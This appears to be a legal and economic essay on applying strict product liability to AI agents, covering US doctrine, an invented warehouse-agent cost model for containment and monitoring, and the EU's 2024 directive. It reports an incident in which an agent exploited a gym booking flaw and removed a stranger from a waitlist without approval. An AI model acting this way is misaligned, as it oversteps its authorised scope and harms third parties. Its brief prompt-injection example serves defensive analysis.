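# Strict product liability for AI agents and its effect on containment and monitoring

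## What strict product liability is and how it can apply to an AI agent

Strict product liability makes those who make or sell a defective product pay for the harm the defect causes, whether or not they were careless. Courts and legislatures developed it in the twentieth century for physical goods such as power tools, cars and bottled drinks. Lawyers now argue about whether it, or something stricter, should cover AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions in other software or in the world rather than only answering questions. Much of the argument is about deterrence, because a company that expects to pay for an agent's accidents has a reason to limit what the agent can do and to watch what it does. The strength of that reason depends on the exact rule and on whether liability falls on the developer (the company that trains the model or builds the agent) or the deployer (the company or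 person that puts the agent to work and sets its task and access).

A minor incident in Australia in August 2026 involved most of the parties who could end up in court. A man whom ABC News called Andrew asked his agent to get him into a sold-out gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed, as Axios reported in *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It discovered that the software let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. The agent described this as a test that "actually went through", in a message quoted by the security technologist Bruce Schneier in *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026). When Andrew asked it to undo the removal, it replied,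 "Bad news – I can't add them back", according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, noted that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal. Axios called the hack alleged in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, which seems right, since the accounts trace back to ABC's report and Andrew works for a company that sells AI products.

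According to Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot*, the agent was OpenClaw running Anthropic's Claude model. OpenClaw is an open-source program created by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, and it runs on the user's own machine (Li, *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*). Anthropic made the model, Steinberger and other contributors made the agent software, Andrew deployed it, and someone else wrote the booking software, which had a security flaw. The question is which of them, if any, would owe the stranger money.

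### Who pays under each rule

Negligence is the default in US law. The injured person must prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is liable, but a careful driver who skids into the cyclist on invisible ice is not. Courts sometimes decide what was reasonable with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which omitting a precaution is negligent when B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident it would have prevented, and L the size of the loss. The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, doubts that negligence law works smoothly for agents, because a victim often cannot tell whether the harm came from substandard development or from the ordinary error rate of a good system. The gym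 stranger could blame Andrew for asking to jump the queue and leaving the method open, the makers of the model and the agent for weak safeguards, and the developers of the booking software for the missing check.

Strict liability applies regardless of how much care someone took. The keeper of a tiger pays when it mauls a visitor, however good the fence was. A strict rule for deployers would make Andrew pay the gym bill, and a strict rule for developers would make Anthropic or OpenClaw's makers pay it. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a proposal by three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to borrow more from the law of animals. They sort AI systems by how risky they are and by whether some person or organization is responsible for them. A low-risk system with a clear owner is like a Pomeranian, and its owner fixes its mistakes and compensates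 anyone it hurts. A system that ranks emergency-room patients is like a pit bull and needs closer regulation. Andrew's agent was unusually resourceful but presumably belongs in the low-risk group.

US law also applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon activities that stay highly risky despite reasonable care. A demolition company that blasts with dynamite pays for the neighbor's cracked foundation even if its crew followed every procedure. Booking gym classes is clearly not abnormally dangerous, so the stranger could not recover damages under this rule.

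Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. If a pizzeria's employee carelessly runs into a pedestrian on a delivery, the pizzeria pays. The analogy between Andrew and an employer fails because an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot owe duties or commit a wrong, as Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* points out. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, still think that a negligence rule with possible vicarious liability may suit agents better as they become more autonomous and more like services. They add that employers are also liable for their own negligent hiring (choosing someone without reasonable checks) and negligent supervision. Both apply to a deployer without treating software as a person.

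Strict product liability falls between negligence and the tiger rule. If a cola bottle explodes in a customer's face because of a hairline fracture in the glass, the bottler is liable however good its inspections were. The customer must prove that the bottle was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the bottler was careless. The harm must also be of the right kind, typically physical injury or property damage, as the law professor Catherine Sharkey (2024) notes in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. A lost place in a gym class would probably not qualify. The claim would be much stronger if the agent had removed a patient from a clinic's waiting list and the patient's illness had worsened during the delay. The court would also have to accept that the agent was a product, which US courts are still working out.

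### Where the rule came from

In the nineteenth century, someone injured by a product could usually sue only the party that had sold it to them. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue the carmaker directly, but only for negligence, which was hard to prove when it happened inside the manufacturer's factory. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued for dropping the negligence requirement in a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. The court adopted his view in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), in which a piece of wood had flown out of a home power tool and hit a man in the forehead. It held that a manufacturer is strictly liable when a defect in an article it puts on the market injures someone. Two years later, the American Law Institute included strict liability for defective products in section 402A of its *Restatement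 (Second) of Torts*, an influential but non-binding summary of US law. A 1985 European Community directive made producers liable, without proof of fault, for products less safe than people are entitled to expect. Its successor, which explicitly includes software as a product, applies from 9 December 2026.

According to Sharkey, courts made the change because manufacturers were in the best position to test products and track failures, they could spread losses through insurance or prices, and victims struggled to find evidence of what had gone wrong on the assembly line. These reasons apply fairly well to AI. Herbosch similarly argues that developers should be held responsible because they choose the training data, the model design and the safeguards, and hardly anyone else can detect or repair a fault in such an opaque system.

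### Kinds of defect, and why "strict" is often close to negligence

US law recognizes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in a bottle. A design defect is a danger built into every copy. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger that is not obvious.

Liability for manufacturing defects is fully strict, but agents will seldom have such defects because copies of a program are normally identical. An example might be a version accidentally released without its approval check. Most harmful outputs come from training, and Herbosch expects courts to treat those as design defects. His longer article, *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), argues for classifying inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make liability for it fully strict. This stretches the category, since the developer usually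 trained on exactly the data it meant to use, but a lot of money could depend on the classification.

A plaintiff suing over a failure to warn in the gym case would argue that nobody told Andrew his agent might exploit security holes to finish a task. Herbosch cautions that warnings convey the risks of complex systems badly. They also do little to protect a stranger who never sees them. The duty to warn still matters for monitoring, because it continues after the sale. Sharkey concludes that a developer that has tested its model before release and documented the effort still cannot ignore the risks that emerge in use.

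Courts use two tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Andrew's agent looks defective on this test, since few people who ask an agent to move them up a list expect it to delete someone else. But expectations about agents are unsettled, and the more often agents misbehave in public, the harder it becomes to claim that the misbehavior was unexpected.

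Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer design that was feasible. The *Restatement (Third)* of 1998 sets out the most demanding version, which requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that keeps the useful features and reduces the risk. According to Sharkey, courts have not widely adopted that version, but most apply some form of the risk-utility test.

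When a jury judges a design by comparing it with a safer alternative, strict liability works much like negligence. Suppose that a confirmation step before every cancellation would impose a burden B, counting both engineering time and users' patience, and would have prevented an expected loss of P × L. The jury will find the original design defective if B is smaller than P × L, which is Hand's formula for negligence. A developer that has already adopted every safer design worth its burden is therefore not liable for the accidents that remain, whereas the keeper of a tiger is liable even for accidents that no worthwhile precaution would have prevented.

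Strict liability still differs from negligence in some ways. The jury examines the product rather than the company's conduct, so the plaintiff has less need to establish what people inside an AI lab knew. Sharkey considers this one of the main attractions of product liability for AI. Gabison and Xian note that the plaintiff can sue any company in the supply chain, including a seller that did not help design the product. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

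Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law, US judges who regard AI as useful to society will probably not hold its makers strictly liable. Plaintiffs would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. For harms caused by an agent's design, strict liability and negligence may both depend largely on what precaution was available and what it would have cost.

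### Precautions as safer designs

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on those precautions, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It covers two broad kinds of control, containment and monitoring. Containment keeps an agent within a set environment and set permissions (the accounts, data, tools and actions it may use). Monitoring means recording and checking what the agent does, so that people can stop or trace harm. The agencies direct their advice on design mainly to developers, and their advice on deployment and operation to vendors and operators. The table roughly follows that split, and its last column gives the argument a plaintiff's lawyer might make.

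| Precaution | Developer controls | Deployer controls | Possible "safer design" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | What access the agent requests, and how finely users can limit it | Which accounts, data and tools the agent gets | An agent that starts with almost no access and requests more for each task |
| Isolated environment | Whether the agent comes with a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) | Which machine and network it runs on | A sandbox that is on by default |
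| Approval before irreversible acts | Which acts make the agent stop and ask | Who approves, and how carefully | An agent that cannot delete, cancel or pay without a person's consent |
| Logs | What the agent's software records, and in what form | How long to keep the records, and who reads them | Readable logs that the agent cannot alter |
| Live monitoring | Tools that detect odd behavior and pause the agent | Staff who respond to alerts | An automatic pause when behavior departs from the task |
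| Shutdown and rollback | A stop control and saved earlier states | A rehearsed procedure for using them | A stop control that works in the middle of a task |

The approval step is the plaintiff's best candidate in the gym episode. The agencies recommend human approval wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as before an agent deletes critical records, and they want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. A developer would answer that an agent that keeps stopping to ask is not much use, but the guidance suggests classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility and interrupting only for the serious ones. Cancelling another person's booking could easily be classified as serious.

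Australia's Digital Transformation Agency includes kill switches and rollback in its standard for government agents. These can restore a deployer's own systems to a safe state, but rollback would have done little for the stranger, because the waitlist was in somebody else's system and the agent could not put the entry back. For acts that affect third parties, the useful controls are mostly those that work before the agent acts.

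A missing log rarely causes an injury, so a plaintiff will struggle to argue that it is the design defect responsible, even though the log may be the only way to prove what happened. A plaintiff has a stronger design claim over missing live monitoring if the monitoring could have paused the agent in time. But the agencies warn that agents can outpace human monitoring and that their logs are often bulky and repetitive. A pause function is part of the product, but whether anyone at the company reads the alerts is a matter of conduct, which a plaintiff would more naturally raise as negligence.

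Deployers mostly fall outside product liability because they neither make nor sell the agent. In an example from the joint guidance, an organization gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction". An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses and approves payments with the agent's privileges. The organization chose that access, and if it is liable, the most likely ground is negligent selection or supervision. The law firm Mallesons expects Australian organizations to be liable in many cases for what their agents do, including for negligence. Herbosch would scale users' responsibility to their ability to make an informed choice about deployment, which would make Andrew more responsible than most gym-goers, given his job.

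However, a developer cannot always avoid liability by blaming the deployer's settings. If broad access was the default, or if the agent offered no practical way to narrow it, the plaintiff can argue that the default was a design defect. In the gym case, Andrew decided what OpenClaw could reach from his machine, OpenClaw's makers decided whether it had to stop and ask, and Anthropic's training shaped what Claude did when it found something unsecured.

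## A worked example: what each liability rule leads a company to spend on controlling an agent

The precautions that the six cyber security agencies recommend all take engineering time or staff, or slow work down. A company that cares only about money will adopt one when it saves more in expected liability than it costs. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) models this choice, and writers on AI liability still use and dispute the model. Applied to agents, the model has the company choose a care level, which is how much it spends on precautions for each use of the agent, and an activity level, which is how often and for which tasks it uses the agent.

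Suppose a company spends v on precautions each time its agent is used, and the use has a probability p of ending in an accident that causes a loss L. Raising v lowers p, but each extra dollar lowers it by less. Each use costs society v + p × L on average, and the efficient level of care minimizes this sum. Some accidents will still happen at that level, because preventing them would cost more than the harm they do.

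A strictly liable company pays v and expects to pay p × L, so its expected cost equals society's. Under negligence, it pays only v if it takes the level of care that courts require, called due care; otherwise it also expects to pay p × L.

### An invented company and its four options

This case and its figures are invented. A company builds an AI agent and uses it to run the refrigeration in its warehouses. One batch of tasks is a month's work at one warehouse. In an accident, the agent releases ammonia, and the people and businesses nearby lose $1,000,000. For each batch, the company can leave the agent uncontrolled, or narrow its permissions so that it can adjust temperatures but not open certain valves. It can add live monitoring that pauses the agent when the readings look wrong, or have an engineer approve every action. To keep the arithmetic readable, the example uses accident risks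 far higher than anyone would tolerate in a real plant.

| Controls | Cost of controls | Accident risk | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Narrow permissions | $8,000 | 2% | $20,000 | $28,000 |
| Narrow permissions and live monitoring | $20,000 | 0.5% | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Human approval of every act | $60,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 | $61,000 |

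Monitoring gives the lowest total, $25,000. It costs $12,000 more than narrow permissions alone and prevents another $15,000 of expected harm. Human approval costs a further $40,000 and prevents only $4,000 more, so the safest option has the highest total, higher even than having no controls. Without any liability, the company would spend nothing and the neighbors would bear the whole $50,000 in expected harm.

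### What the company spends under each rule

Under strict liability the company faces the totals in the last column, so it chooses monitoring.

Negligence leads to the same choice if the court applies Judge Hand's formula accurately. Omitting monitoring saves $12,000 but causes $15,000 of expected harm, so it is negligent. A company that adds monitoring pays $20,000 for controls and owes nothing for the accidents that still occur, while with narrow permissions alone it would pay $8,000 for controls plus $20,000 in expected damages. After an accident at a monitored warehouse, the neighbors collect $1,000,000 under strict liability and nothing under negligence.

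The result changes if courts can judge only part of what the company does. Permissions are fairly easy to judge because a lawyer can show a jury the list. The quality of live monitoring depends on how well someone tuned the alerts and how quickly the staff responded, which is harder to reconstruct. Suppose courts therefore treat narrow permissions as due care. The company then spends $8,000 on narrow permissions and stops, because spending another $12,000 on monitoring would save it nothing. Expected harm stays at $20,000 per batch, and the victims bear all of it. Shavell argues more generally that companies will tend to underinvest in any precaution that courts leave out of the standard, and gives research into safety technology as an example. Strict liability avoids this problem because the court does not have to judge the precautions.

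Courts can also set the standard of care too high. If due care required human approval of every act, compliance would cost the company $60,000. Installing monitoring and paying for its accidents as a negligent party would cost a total of $25,000, so the company would do that instead, which is the same choice it would make under strict liability.

A design-defect claim under the risk-utility test gives the same figures as negligence. The agent is defective only if it lacks monitoring, so the maker spends $20,000 and owes nothing for the remaining 0.5% risk. The consumer-expectations test could be harsher, since few people expect a refrigeration agent to release gas into the neighborhood, however well its maker designed it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School calls this test arguably the only genuinely strict form of liability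 for design defects. He adds that courts could often reach a similar result in negligence by inferring carelessness from the accident.

### Whether to use the agent at all

Suppose a batch is worth $22,000 to the company before the cost of controls. Under negligence, the company pays $20,000 for monitoring, keeps $2,000 and goes ahead. The batch also causes $5,000 of expected harm, so society loses $3,000 on it. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for both the monitoring and the harm, $25,000 in total, so it leaves the warehouse to its human operators.

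The same is true of every batch worth between $20,000 and $25,000. The gap is much wider when courts treat narrow permissions as enough, because the company then uses the agent for any batch worth more than $8,000, although each one really costs $28,000. Shavell gives the example of a careful driver who is liable only for negligence and goes out on a whim, because the driver isn't liable for the extra risk to pedestrians.

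The argument also holds if the company sells the agent's work to other warehouses. In a competitive market, a batch would cost $20,000 under negligence and $25,000 under strict liability. A customer who valued it at $22,000 would buy only at the lower price. Strict liability can thus reduce the use of agents without any court deciding which uses are worthwhile.

A court could in principle find a company negligent simply for running the agent. Shavell doubts that courts are equipped for this, because they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce. Ramakrishnan disagrees when it comes to the release of powerful AI models, in a reply to the law professor Gabriel Weil, who argues that negligence covers only the precautions a developer takes and not its decision to go ahead. Ramakrishnan points out that courts already hold drug companies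 negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and he expects juries to be unsympathetic to a developer who says it could not have prevented its model's behavior. His argument seems right for a single, conspicuous decision such as a release. It is less convincing for a company deciding whether to use its agent in a fortieth warehouse, which looks more like a driver deciding whether to make an extra trip.

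All of this assumes that the victims are strangers. If the accidents instead spoiled a customer's own stock, a customer who knew the risk would add an expected loss of $5,000 to the $20,000 price and turn down the batch, which is worth $22,000, even under negligence. A customer who believed that the risk was only 0.1% would add $1,000 and buy. Customers' knowledge matters even more when sellers have no liability. If customers know the average risk of all agents but cannot tell a monitored agent from an unmonitored one, a seller cannot charge extra for monitoring and has no reason to provide it. Where customers can judge the product, the market gives sellers some of the same incentive to control risk that liability would. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, accordingly expects insurers to have more to contribute on accidents that hurt outsiders than on those that hurt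 customers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks, and so has a commercial interest in the question.

### When victims cannot trace the harm

So far, the example has assumed that every victim knows whom to sue. In practice, the neighbors may be unable to show whether the agent opened the valve or the valve was worn out, and the company may not want to help them find out. The next table gives the company's own costs if victims can trace only half of the accidents to it, and its costs if they can trace every accident but it has only $700,000 to pay with. Both negligence columns assume that courts require monitoring.

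| Controls | Strict liability, half traced | Negligence, half traced | Strict liability, $700,000 in assets | Negligence, $700,000 in assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25,000 | $25,000 | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| Narrow permissions | $18,000 | $18,000 | $22,000 | $22,000 |
| Narrow permissions and live monitoring | $22,500 | $20,000 | $23,500 | $20,000 |
| Human approval of every act | $60,500 | $60,000 | $60,700 | $60,000 |

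With half of the accidents untraced, the strictly liable company chooses narrow permissions rather than monitoring, because monitoring costs an extra $12,000 but now saves only $7,500 in expected damages. Under negligence it makes the same choice by a smaller margin, since its total cost, including expected damages, is $18,000 with narrow permissions and $20,000 with monitoring. The company would choose monitoring only if victims traced at least 80% of accidents under strict liability, or at least 60% under negligence.

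Courts could correct this by doubling the damages. A company that pays $2,000,000 for half of its accidents expects to pay the same as one that pays $1,000,000 for all of them, so monitoring is again the cheapest choice under either rule. More generally, the multiplier should be one divided by the chance of being held liable. This is the main economic case for punitive damages, which are awards beyond the victim's loss. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award them if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

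US law does not set punitive damages this way. Courts look at how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was, and often at how rich the defendant is. A company that had behaved decently would probably pay only ordinary damages, even if most of its accidents never came to light. The US Supreme Court also indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. A punitive award of nine times the loss, plus compensation, covers the harm from all of a company's accidents if victims trace one in ten to it, but not if they trace far fewer.

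Monitoring complicates the repair, because it usually produces the records that let victims trace an accident. Suppose they can trace half of the accidents at an unmonitored warehouse and all of those at a monitored one. Under strict liability with ordinary damages, narrow permissions cost the company $18,000 and monitoring costs $25,000, so the incentive to monitor the agent is even weaker than before. Doubling the damages in every case no longer helps, since monitoring would then cost $30,000 and narrow permissions $28,000. Courts would have to double the damages only for companies whose accidents are hard to trace, so that a company with good records pays less per accident. The costs would then be $28,000 without monitoring and $25,000 with it. Ramakrishnan describes a related problem with safety testing: a developer can use its test records to show that it was diligent, but the same records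 may help plaintiffs prove what caused the harm and what the developer knew.

### When the company cannot pay

A company cannot lose more than it has. "Judgment proof" is the legal term for a defendant who cannot pay the full amount a court awards. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who may cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as though it cost $30,000.

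If the warehouse company has only $700,000, an accident costs it that amount even if the court orders it to pay more. As the table shows, strict liability then leads it to choose narrow permissions, which cost $22,000 including expected liability, over monitoring, which costs $23,500. Negligence still leads it to choose monitoring, which costs $20,000, compared with $22,000 for narrow permissions. Spending the extra $12,000 on monitoring eliminates the company's $14,000 expected liability under negligence but only reduces it to $3,500 under strict liability.

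The asset levels at which each rule stops working follow from setting the costs equal. Let A be the company's assets, up to $1,000,000. Under strict liability the company is indifferent between the two options when

$8,000 + 0.02 × A = $20,000 + 0.005 × A,

which gives A = $800,000. Under negligence, monitoring removes the last term, so the condition is

$8,000 + 0.02 × A = $20,000,

and A = $600,000. Between these two figures, negligence produces monitoring and strict liability does not. Below $600,000 neither does, and below about $267,000 the company does not even bother to narrow the agent's permissions. Shavell proves the general version, in which negligence keeps an injurer at the efficient level of care down to lower assets than strict liability does.

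One objection concerns Shavell's assumption that care costs effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* argues that when care costs money, the ranking can reverse, with strict liability producing more care than negligence. Victims can't collect money the company has already spent on controls. In the warehouse case, accounting for this moves the thresholds slightly, to $804,000 and $608,000, but doesn't change the ranking. Shavell had also considered the effect of such spending and thought it unimportant.

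Ramakrishnan uses the insolvency argument against strict liability for AI developers, some of whose models might cause more harm than any company could pay for. He also argues that under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell management that following best practice offers some protection from ruin. The lawyer loses that argument under strict liability, and Ramakrishnan expects businesspeople and programmers to make more of the decisions. His argument depends on courts knowing what best practice is. In the warehouse case, if a court accepted narrow permissions as best practice, no company of any size would monitor the agent.

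Insolvency also encourages too much activity. With $700,000 in assets, the strictly liable company will take on any batch worth more than $22,000, even though each batch costs society $28,000 when narrow permissions are the only control.

Insolvency and untraced harm have similar effects on care but need different remedies. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, criticize earlier writers for using the terms for them interchangeably. A company that can pay for 80% of the harm and one that pays in full for 80% of its accidents both expect to pay 80 cents for each dollar of damage. But doubling the damages has no effect on a company that could not pay the original amount, and it can bankrupt one that could. For example, a strictly liable company with $1,500,000 in assets can pay ordinary damages of $1,000,000. If victims trace only half of its accidents and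 the court doubles the award to $2,000,000, the company can pay only three quarters of what it owes, and narrow permissions again cost it slightly less than monitoring.

Compulsory insurance is a common remedy for insolvency. The $700,000 company would not buy full cover voluntarily, because part of the premium would pay for losses that now fall on its victims. If the law requires it to insure for $1,000,000, the effect depends on whether the insurer can check its controls. An insurer that can check them will charge about $5,000 with monitoring and $20,000 with narrow permissions alone, and the company will choose monitoring. If the insurer cannot check, the premium is the same whatever the company does, so the company spends least by dropping every control. That is worse than no insurance, because the uninsured company at least narrowed the agent's permissions. Shavell thinks insurers can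 verify equipment more easily than behavior, such as how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. For agents, this suggests that an insurer can more easily confirm that monitoring software exists than that anyone responds to its alerts.

The law can instead require companies to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may keep out companies that ought to be operating. If the work were worth $60,000 a batch, a company with $700,000 in assets could cover the full $25,000 cost and still make a good profit, yet a $1,000,000 minimum would exclude it. Courts or legislatures can also extend liability to a richer party with some control over the company, such as a parent corporation.

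Under direct regulation, the company would have to install monitoring whatever its assets. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations in choosing between regulation and liability: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether they will face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Regulation looks better when companies are poor or their accidents are hard to trace, if the regulator knows what to require. But it does not correct the activity level, because a company that pays $20,000 for the required monitoring and nothing for its accidents will still take on the $22,000 batch.

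### The assumptions that matter most

The example assumes that the company knows its risks. Suppose it believes narrow permissions leave a risk of 1.5%, when the true figure is 2%. Under strict liability, it would choose narrow permissions, because they would appear to cost $23,000, against $25,000 for monitoring. Under negligence, it would still install monitoring, which would cost it $20,000, against $23,000 for narrow permissions. A clear legal standard can therefore protect the public from a moderately overconfident company. Trout thinks overconfidence is common in the AI industry, which is young and full of start-ups backed by venture capital.

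But the standard depends on the court having accurate information. If the court believes that monitoring lowers the risk from 2% to 1%, when it actually lowers it to 0.5%, it will weigh a benefit of $10,000 against a cost of $12,000 and accept narrow permissions as sufficient. Under strict liability, only the company needs to know the figures. Developers probably understand their own agents better than judges do, which favors strict liability as long as developers are honest with themselves.

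The incentive to monitor also depends on courts applying the standard consistently. If juries excuse half of the companies that skipped monitoring, narrow permissions cost $18,000 and monitoring costs $20,000, so the incentive disappears, as it did when half of the accidents went untraced.

Finally, the people near the warehouse can do little to protect themselves. But many agent accidents will happen inside other people's software, as in the Australian gym case, and those victims often can protect themselves. Suppose the monitored agent works in another firm's system, with the same $5,000 of expected harm per batch, and that firm could halve the harm with a check costing $1,000. The firm would add the check under negligence, because it bears the loss, but would have no financial reason to under strict liability with full compensation. Courts can address this by refusing compensation to victims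 who were themselves careless, a defense known as contributory negligence.

Even then, the firm has no reason to limit how much of its business it exposes to agents, because it will receive compensation as long as it is careful. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on losses and care can give both sides the right activity level, since each would have to bear the entire loss. He suggests that this may explain why the law applies strict liability to wild animals and ultrahazardous activities, where the injurer is doing something unusual and the victims are going about their normal lives. The neighbors of a warehouse fit that description of victims better than a business that invites agents into its systems does.

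## The European directive that makes software a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the directive of 1985, lists software among the products whose manufacturers are liable without proof of fault. In the United States, by contrast, a person injured by an AI agent may first have to argue that the agent is a product. Each of the EU's 27 member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Their rules may be neither stricter nor more lenient than the directive, except where it expressly allows them to differ.

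As in US product law, liability under the directive is strict only in a limited sense, because the injured person must still prove that a defect caused the damage. A developer's incentive to control its agent therefore depends on what courts accept as a defect, how easily victims can prove one, and which losses they can recover.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

An agent is a product whether it runs on the user's machine or on the developer's servers. The European Union explains this in the directive's recitals, the paragraphs of reasons before the articles, and adds that the provider of an AI system should count as its manufacturer. It excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from what counts as a product. A chatbot's developer might use that exclusion against a claim over bad advice, but it would hardly help the developer of an agent that deletes a file, because that damage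 comes from running the software.

A bank that sells someone else's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer. So does a company that develops a product for its own use, which would include the hypothetical warehouse company that built an agent to run its refrigeration. Residents who breathed the ammonia could claim against that company, but neighboring businesses could not, because the directive compensates only natural persons (humans, not companies).

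If an agent contains a defective component, such as another company's model, the victim can sue the makers of both the agent and the model, and either may have to pay the full amount. The model's developer is not liable if it proves that the fault lay in the design of the agent built around the model. When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, as many leading AI developers are, the victim can also sue its importer or its authorized representative in the EU.

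A developer can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party contributed to the damage. If a careless deployer gives a defective agent far more access than its task needs, the developer still owes the victim full compensation, and would have to rely on national law or their contract to recover any of it from the deployer. This gives developers a reason to make narrow permissions the default rather than leave the choice to their customers.

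Ordinary deployers are not manufacturers. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT. She remains liable for mistakes in the letters under the existing rules, but using the software does not make her its manufacturer. A deployer becomes a manufacturer when it substantially modifies an agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others or puts it into service. Unless product-safety law sets another threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates, changes or increases a hazard. Connecting an office agent to the company calendar would not qualify, but retraining it to adjust hospital infusion pumps probably would.

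Deployers who want to stay outside the directive thus have some reason to keep an agent to the uses its developer planned for. However, a developer with a cursory risk assessment has foreseen less, so under this definition it can more easily call a customer's change substantial. When courts judge the original agent, they can limit this effect by asking which uses were reasonably foreseeable.

The directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. OpenClaw, the open-source agent in the Australian gym case, might qualify, depending on how its makers fund and distribute it. The exemption does not cover software supplied in exchange for money, or for personal data that the supplier uses for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that builds a free agent into a commercial product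 is liable for defects in the agent, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. A user who installs the free version directly may have nobody to sue except the developer of a commercial model that the agent runs on. The directive therefore gives companies that package free agents a financial reason to add an approval step, but it gives the volunteers no such reason.

### What makes an agent defective

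A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectations test, although European courts may apply it less strictly than the wording suggests. In a 2009 case about side airbags that had gone off without a collision, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked which safer designs had been technically possible and reasonable for the manufacturer, much as an American jury does under the risk-utility test. If courts ask the same about agents, the directive will work much like negligence.

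Article 7 lists circumstances the court must take into account. The table gives those most relevant to agents, with invented examples.

| Circumstance | Example | Control it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably foreseeable use, including predictable misuse | A tired user approves a long list of actions without reading it | Approval requests that are rare, short and clear |
| Ability to learn or gain new features after release | An agent that keeps notes on past tasks picks up a harmful shortcut | Limits on learning, and fresh tests after each change |
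| Foreseeable effects of connected products | An agent acts on a false reading from a cheap smoke sensor and unlocks the front door | Narrow permissions for connected devices |
| Safety requirements, including cybersecurity | An agent obeys instructions that an attacker hid in a web page | Patching, and an isolated environment |
| Failure of a product meant to prevent damage | A monitoring tool does not pause an agent that is wiping a disk | Shutdown controls that work under pressure |

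Developers cannot meet the public's expectations with disclaimers. According to the recitals, a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that the agent sometimes makes mistakes will not help them much.

Under the recital on learning, a manufacturer that designs a product to be able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable when that behavior causes harm. Most agents run on models that stay the same between releases, but many agents store notes from earlier tasks or install new tools, and a court could treat either as learning or as gaining a feature. A developer can reduce its exposure to liability by restricting what the agent stores and repeating the safety tests whenever the agent gains a tool. If learning changes an agent enough to count as a substantial modification, the law treats the result as a new product, and the ten-year period after which most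 claims expire starts again.

Prompt injection, the use of hidden instructions like those in the fourth row, matters a great deal for agents that read email or browse the web. If the agent was defective because it was too easy to hijack, the developer owes full compensation even though a criminal gave the instructions. This gives developers a reason to use controls that still work after an attacker has hijacked the agent, such as a sandbox or a spending limit.

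The directive gives developers mixed incentives to shut an agent down. A product that depends on the internet may be defective if it becomes unsafe when the connection drops, so an agent that loses contact with its monitor should stop. However, a court may consider a recall when deciding whether a product was defective, although a recall does not create a presumption that it was. Withdrawing an unsafe agent is usually still the better choice, even if a cautious lawyer might advise against doing so conspicuously, because every further accident adds to the developer's liability and the directive forbids any cap on it. The 1985 directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical items with the same defect, and Germany set its cap at €85 million. Such a cap would have been valuable to software companies, because a design fault is present in every copy.

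Even with no cap on liability, a small developer can run out of money, and the directive does not require developers to carry insurance. Member states may set up funds for victims whose manufacturer cannot pay, but these funds do not make the manufacturer more careful.

### Updates and the defenses they remove

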